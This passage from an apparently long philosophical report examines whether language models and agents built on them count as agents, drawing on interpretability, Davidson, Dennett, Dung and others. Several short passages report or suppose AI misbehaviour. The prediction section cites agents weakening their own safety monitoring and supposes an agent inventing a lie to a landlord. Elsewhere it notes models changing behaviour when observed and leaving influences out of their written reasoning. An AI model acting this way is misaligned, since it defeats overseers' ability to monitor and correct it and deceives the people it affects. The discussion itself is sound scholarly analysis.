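Even a state that met all eight requirements would only partly explain a behaviour. Potter and Mitchell warn against treating control over behaviour as a full account of its causes. In their view, neuroscientists who produce a behaviour by switching on a few neurons have learned what prompt the rest of the nervous system reacts to. They quote the neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin, who says that activating a circuit is sufficient for *us* to see the behaviour, which doesn't mean the circuit is sufficient for the animal to behave.

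They describe three ways an explanation can become too narrow. It can cite the activity of an animal's neurons instead of its thoughts, a few parts of the brain instead of the whole, or the state of the brain at one moment instead of a long history. As a remedy, they point to the biologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions about any behaviour: what it is for, how it evolved, what mechanism produces it, and how it developed during the animal's life.

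Adding the "rabbit" features to a model's activations answers only part of the question about mechanism. It doesn't explain how training produced those features or why later layers respond to them by writing a comparison. The weights also help cause the line, but an experiment that holds them fixed can't show what they contribute. To find out, researchers would have to change the weights or compare models at different stages of training.

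*Causal Explanation from a Conceptual Engineering Perspective* is more positive about control, treating it as one of the main goals of causal explanation. If reducing stressful events reduces depression, those events are relevant causes, even though nobody has described every step in the brain. The paper doesn't claim that any one such cause gives a complete explanation, so it is compatible with Potter and Mitchell's warning.

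Potter and Mitchell's 2022 paper made a stronger claim, that neural patterns have causal power "solely by virtue of what they mean" to the organism. The experiments on networks don't support a claim that strong. A patched-in state can affect the output through the same connections whether it has its usual meaning or, like (3, 2, 1), never occurs in an ordinary run. Researchers must therefore show separately that an effect depends on content.

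It is uncertain how far researchers can go beyond explaining single states towards a complete account of a model. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, by breaking models down into readable components and describing how those components interact. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team was focusing more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One of Lindsey's reasons is the growing need to monitor reasoning that models don't write down, so the change is not in itself evidence that a complete account is impossible. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, had described a similar move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models.

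Even tiny networks are hard to explain completely. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes models that the Alignment Research Center trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest model that its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into another with 432 parameters but failed to understand it fully. By comparison, the network of sixteen facts has about 73 parameters.

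Cammarata is more optimistic, and argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Hilton is talking about understanding everything a network does, and someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata's result would make it easier to find candidates for *R*, but researchers would still need to test them.

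Researchers can show that one state drives one behaviour without explaining the whole model. Lindsey says that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate why its models misbehaved, and that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted or which features of the situation influenced its decision. Researchers can test claims about these particular causes against the eight requirements.

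## What inner causes add to the case for calling a system an agent

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses like an intelligent person by looking up every reply. In the Turing test, a human judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in separate rooms for a fixed time. Block's programmers list every conversation that could fit into that time and in which the machine's side makes sense. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and outputs the next line. The machine would pass the test, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" (quoted in lecture slides by Grant, 2022).

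Nobody could build this machine, because if the judge chose from 1,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, it would need to store 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations. But it only has to be conceivable to show that a system could behave intelligently without being intelligent. If that is possible, what goes on inside a system matters to whether it is intelligent, and presumably to whether it acts.

The machine has inner causes, since a stored line causes each reply and deleting the line would change the reply. But it has no state that contributes to many replies. If you learn that your boiler is broken, that one belief can affect what you say about the weather, your landlord and your weekend. The machine needs a separate stored line for each of those remarks. The example therefore supports requiring a particular kind of inner cause, one that many different responses share.

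During training, a network can move from memorising answers to using a general method. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a model that learned to add numbers that wrap round, as hours do on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Early on, it got every training problem right but did badly on new ones, because it had memorised the answers. After 10,000 passes through its training data, it had learned a general method and did well on new problems too. It got the training problems right at both stages, so those answers alone could not have shown which method it was using.

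A defender of behavioural tests can fairly reply that the new problems did tell them apart, and that any finite table will lack an entry if the conversation goes on long enough. Success in enough new situations is therefore evidence of the right kind of inner cause, even before anyone looks inside.

### The climber and the steered model

The right inner state can also cause a movement in the wrong way. The philosopher Bill Brewer discusses Davidson's example of an exhausted climber who is desperate to be rid of the weight and danger of holding her partner on a rope. She realises that letting go would achieve this, and the thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens and he falls. Her belief and desire gave her a reason to let go and caused her grip to loosen, but she didn't drop him intentionally. *On deviant causal chains* quotes Davidson's own version, in which the climber may never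 even have chosen to loosen his hold. Such cases, which philosophers call deviant causal chains, show that having a reason that causes the matching movement is not enough for acting intentionally.

The climber seems to lack control. Suppose the rope ran through a clamp that she had to open to drop her partner. If she had decided to drop him, she would open it, but if the thought merely unnerved her, her fingers would loosen as before and he would stay where he was. In the nervous case, her desire causes a movement but doesn't adapt it to what she wants.

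Steering a language model differs from the climber's case in where the abnormality occurs. The climber's desire arose normally but reached her hand by an abnormal route. When researchers added "green" features to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the state had an abnormal origin, but the model then fitted the rest of the line to it, whereas a nervous slip doesn't adjust to its surroundings. The misleading patch in the tiny network is more like the climber's slip, because it produced the right output through a hidden value that never otherwise changes.

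Steering is better compared to hypnosis, where one person puts a state in another that guides what they do. Egan's case of the hypnotised killer suggests that we would hesitate to call the killing the person's own act, even if the state caused the movement in the normal way. Steering is therefore weak evidence that a model acts for its own reasons when nobody intervenes.

### Reasons that cause actions

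Theories of agency disagree about what a system needs besides an inner cause to count as an agent. Two test cases show the differences, the thermostat and the personal agent that emails its user's landlord about a broken boiler. This boiler agent consists of a language model, a program that runs it in a loop, a timer, stored notes and an email account.

On Davidson's theory, the boiler agent acts only if something like a belief and a desire causes the email. The thermostat has no beliefs if beliefs have to combine with different desires to produce different actions, as in Ludwig's example of the insult. We could call the bend in its strip a belief that the room is cold and the position of its contact a desire for 68 degrees, but the bend has only one possible effect.

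The boiler agent does better, because the model can combine one note with another. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which keep their plans and information as English sentences, can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of accounts. One of these, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, requires that the states have contents the world can match or fail to match, that they have causal powers, and that the generalisations of common-sense psychology be largely true of them. For example, a system that wants the boiler fixed should tend to do what it believes will fix it. *AI Wellbeing* accepts that some theories might exclude language agents because their internal makeup differs so much from ours.

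A note that reads "get the boiler fixed" counts as a desire only if it guides what the agent does. Experiments have found that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, which is a reason for caution about treating what it writes as its desires.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* accepts that language models have internal representations that cause their outputs, but leaves open whether they have stable dispositions to act. A small change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. One possible answer is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own goal, such as winning at chess or writing a poem. Another is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which explains its varied outputs.

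The first answer suits the boiler agent, whose notes can preserve a goal after a conversation ends. The second answer needs independent evidence, perhaps from inside the model, because almost any output could please some user.

The paper cites economic games as some support for calling language models agents. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. GPT-3 proposed a more generous split if it had previously played the responder. GPT-4's proposals did not change, but it asked for less as a responder if it had previously been the proposer. This suggests that the models can adjust a strategy to other players, though the paper doesn't present the evidence as decisive.

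### Patterns of behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory requires much less of a system's internal workings. A system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them is a good enough way to explain and predict what it does. The thermostat qualifies in a minimal sense, though the ascription adds little to a description of the strip and the circuit. The boiler agent qualifies more clearly if it keeps pursuing the repair as circumstances change. Block's machine also qualifies, so anyone who holds the theory has to accept this result or argue that our concepts needn't fit a machine that could never exist.

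Friedman and Duede also put behaviour first, but as a matter of method. They argue that researchers need to know what a system does in many contexts before they can work out what its parts are for, not that inner states are irrelevant. They borrow an example from neuroscience about weakly electric fish, which sense objects through electric fields. Researchers had studied the fish by applying signals to the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that these wide signals mostly come from other fish communicating, while prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier method would have missed.

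For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the training and standing instructions, the prompt, the available tools, and how much of the conversation the model can still read. We could take away the boiler agent's email account, give it a telephone line and see whether it calls the landlord. This test separates purposeful behaviour from a slip like the climber's. It works less well if a model changes its behaviour when it detects observation, a possibility Friedman and Duede acknowledge. Evidence about internal states is most useful in that situation.

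### Adapting to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their way of acting if their actions affected the world differently. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly. The rock blocks the water as well as any plug, but it doesn't block the pipe in order to stop the water. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size, so it isn't an agent by this definition.

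Their main illustration is a mouse on ice, standing in the middle of three squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent and on the left with a probability of 10 per cent. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

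and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Moving the cheese, so that it is on the left 90 per cent of the time, reverses these figures. So does making the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. A mouse that learns of either change and switches direction was choosing its direction because of where it led.

The thermostat fails this test because it would still turn on the heater in a cold room if someone changed the heater to cool the room. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, they likewise count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished system, because it no longer adapts.

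A language model's weights are normally fixed too, but it can adapt without changing them. If the boiler agent's notes say that the landlord ignores emails but answers text messages, it may send a text if it can. This adaptation happens in the active state and leaves the standing structure unchanged. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, suggest that language models probably belong on the highest of Dennett's four levels. From lowest to highest, systems on these levels adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others, and a language model can learn from others when people teach it something new in a prompt.

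Block's machine would also seem to pass this test, because its table includes sensible replies to news about the landlord. So passing it doesn't guarantee the right kind of inner cause either. MacDermott and colleagues announce a result that adaptation requires a causal model of what actions lead to, which may narrow the gap. The machine's table would have to contain that information somehow, but spread over an enormous number of separate conversations.

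### Agency in several dimensions

One system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, therefore rates systems on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: the system seeks out or maintains certain states in many kinds of situation.
- Autonomy: it starts its own behaviour and, at higher levels, relies on what it has learned.
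- Efficacy: it affects the world without someone else stepping in.
- Planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons, for example by having beliefs and being able to reflect on them as reasons.

By these standards, a thermostat arguably has more autonomy and efficacy than a plain chatbot. It turns on the furnace without a prompt, and the furnace warms the room. A chatbot waits for a prompt and, as Dung points out, only produces text for someone else to act on. But the thermostat hasn't learned to plan and has no beliefs to reflect on. The boiler agent's timer and email account give it some of the autonomy and efficacy that its language model lacks on its own, so the answer to whether "the AI" is an agent can depend on whether people mean the model or the whole arrangement.

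Inner causes matter most at the higher levels of goal-directedness. Suppose pressing a lever brings food 80 per cent of the time, pulling a chain brings water 90 per cent of the time, and food is worth 10 and water 5. A system with goal-directed control stores these four numbers, works out that the lever is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the chain 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and presses the lever. A system with habitual control also presses the lever, but it has learned only the final values, 8 and 4.5.

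If food becomes worthless, perhaps because the system has had more than enough, the first system recalculates the lever's value as 0 and pulls the chain at once. The second keeps pressing the lever until experience lowers the stored value of 8. Psychologists use tests like this on animals.

According to Dung, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that artificial systems of the first kind act for reasons. They represent the outcomes of their actions and the value of those outcomes, so facts that count in favour of an action lead them to choose it. Butlin also says that reinforcement learning systems more broadly are sensitive to instrumental value. They are trained to maximise total reward over time, so they learn to take steps that bring no immediate reward but make a later one possible.

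Dung objects that goal-directed control is not enough for acting for reasons in the traditional sense. The motor system in a person's brain may also calculate outcomes, but the person can't reflect on or experience those calculations, and we wouldn't call them the person's reasons. This seems right about people, who have other states that we do call their reasons. The implications are less clear for an artificial system whose calculations are the only states that might count as its reasons. Developers train many language models partly by reinforcement learning, but that doesn't settle which kind of control the boiler agent has.

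### Systems that maintain themselves

Inner causes may also seem to weaken the case for agency. If a particular belief or circuit fully determines what a system does, the system itself has nothing left to do and is only the place where these causes operate. By this reasoning, a complete account of how the "rabbit" features led to a line of verse would count against the model's being an agent. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent, and Potter and Mitchell address it in their 2022 paper.

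Potter and Mitchell answer that in living things no part works alone. A bacterium swims towards food using a well-understood pathway from its receptors to its flagellum, the whip-like tail that moves it, but the state of its metabolism constantly changes how that pathway responds. They also argue that beliefs and intentions can't control an agent from inside, because they are always something an agent has. A follower of Davidson could accept that last point and still say that a person is acting when their own reasons cause a movement.

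Potter and Mitchell argue that each of their eight criteria for agency is necessary and a matter of degree. They don't assess thermostats or language models, so the last two columns below are this report's rough application of the criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | Thermostat | Boiler agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A boundary, and work to stay different from the surroundings | No | No, people maintain the hardware |
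| Persistence | Lasting through time, in living things by constant self-renewal | Passively, like a rock | Passively, in stored weights and notes |
| Endogenous activity | Starting some of its own activity | No | Partly, if the loop and timer belong to it |
| Holistic integration | Parts that shape one another so closely that none acts alone | No | Partly, through the loop |
| Low-level indeterminacy | Physical details that don't fully fix what happens next | Yes, like any physical system | Yes, like any physical system |
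| Multiple realisability | Different low-level states that have the same effect | Yes, in a simple way | Yes |
| Historicity | States whose meaning comes from the system's past | Only through its designers | Partly, through training |
| Agent-level normativity | Things that are good or bad for the system as a whole | No | Doubtful |

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) concludes for similar reasons that language models are not agents, and describes ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". The paper requires an agent to produce or at least sustain itself, to have norms that arise from doing so, and to be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium makes its own membrane and the chemicals it runs on, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, and it swims toward sugar and away from poison. People build and maintain ChatGPT, its goals come from a loss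 function that others chose, and it responds to prompts.

They accept that tools and stored notes can make a language model more of a source of its actions. They compare a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals. They also claim that models never notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them. This is out of date, because newer models often correct themselves partway through their written reasoning.

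Barandiaran and Almendros's main objection, that nothing is at stake for the model itself, doesn't depend on that claim. But agency may not require such a stake. Someone who no longer cares about staying alive can still act to save another person. Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that human norms also come from a network of habits that people sustain by acting on them. If habits can give rise to norms in this way, agency doesn't depend on metabolism alone, and it becomes an open question whether an artificial system could sustain habits as people do.

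### When an explanation needs an agent

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes three conditions for free will that don't mention life. The system must be an intentional agent, have alternative possibilities to choose from, and have intentional states that are the difference-making causes of its actions. Experiments on internal states bear most directly on the last condition, which is the test List and Menzies applied to the monkey reaching for food.

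For all three, List asks whether we have to describe the system in these terms to explain its behaviour. The thermostat fails, because a mechanical explanation works just as well. A chess computer also fails, because we can explain its moves by a fixed rule that assigns one move to each position, without mentioning choice. The boiler agent might pass if it is too complex for such an explanation. List doesn't think deterministic algorithms rule out free will, because several actions can be possible given a system's beliefs and goals even if the exact state of its circuits allows only one. He also doesn't think it matters if a system waits for prompts, and compares its agency between tasks to that of a hibernating animal, temporarily on hold.

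This test seems to make free will depend on how well we understand a system. If researchers found a complete and usable mechanical account of a language model, the model would apparently lose its free will without changing. List could reply that an explanation in terms of goals would still be better, because it covers many exact states at once. But by the same reasoning, the chess computer might qualify again, since "it is protecting its queen" is often a better explanation than a list of operations. List mentions the related worry that we may need to refer to the chess computer's goals to state the supposedly goal-free rule.

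### Choosing where the system ends

Kenton and colleagues' thermostat is not an agent on its own but is part of one when we include its designers. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices like this, which together they call a reference frame. We have to decide what lies inside the system, which causal variables to consider, what counts as having a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For instance, if a broken thermostat always sets the room to 20 degrees, we could say that this is its goal and that it succeeds every time, unless we have some principle for ruling out goals like that.

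What the boiler agent can do on its own depends on where we draw its boundary. If we draw it around the weights, the system starts nothing, because the timer is an outside trigger. If we include the timer, the loop and the notes, the system starts its own activity and may pursue the repair for days. The choice of variables also matters, because if we record only whether the agent sends an email, we will miss its switch to text messages.

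Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, though they mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible way to make them. "Arbitrary" seems too strong. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and both are facts. Similarly, once we have specified the system and the behaviour, whether the system would adapt is a matter of fact.

Some frames are also more useful than others. Saying that the broken thermostat has a goal predicts no more than saying that it always sets the room to 20 degrees, but if the frame includes the boiler agent's notes, we can predict what happens when someone edits them. People who disagree about whether a language model is an agent may have different boundaries in mind, and they should state those boundaries before arguing further.

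### Prediction and responsibility

Two boiler agents might behave identically in every test and still differ in a new situation. One might send its email because it represents the boiler as broken and a repair as valuable, while the other has only learned to email the landlord when it sees a note about the boiler. If a plumber fixes the boiler overnight and adds a note about it, the first agent will drop the email and the second may send it anyway. This is the difference between goal-directed and habitual control, and someone who knew which kind an agent had could predict the result. In October 2026, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. The behaviour alone was not enough to identify the inner cause.

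The answer also affects how we divide responsibility among the system, its developer and its user. List thinks moral responsibility requires both free will and the capacity for moral thought. Many animals may have free will in List's sense, but we don't blame them as we blame people. List also discusses philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that we should see such machines as collaborating with people, who initiate, supervise and manage what the machines do. On that view, responsibility would fall mainly on the people.

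Inner causes can help to show which people are responsible for what a system does. Suppose the boiler agent falsely tells the landlord that a child in the flat is ill. If the user's notes contained the lie, the user is the obvious person to blame. If the notes were accurate and the model invented the child because its training had rewarded persuasive messages, the developer bears more of the blame. Giving the same notes to another model, and different notes to the same model, would help to tell these explanations apart. In Dretske's terms, the notes are part of the triggering cause and the training is a structuring cause.

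But the person who contributed more to an outcome doesn't always deserve more of the blame. A developer who tested the model carefully and warned users about invented details might be less at fault than a user who ignored the warning, even if training had more effect on the email. Treating the boiler agent as responsible also wouldn't necessarily excuse anyone else. Employees act for their own reasons, yet their employers can still be liable for what they do at work.
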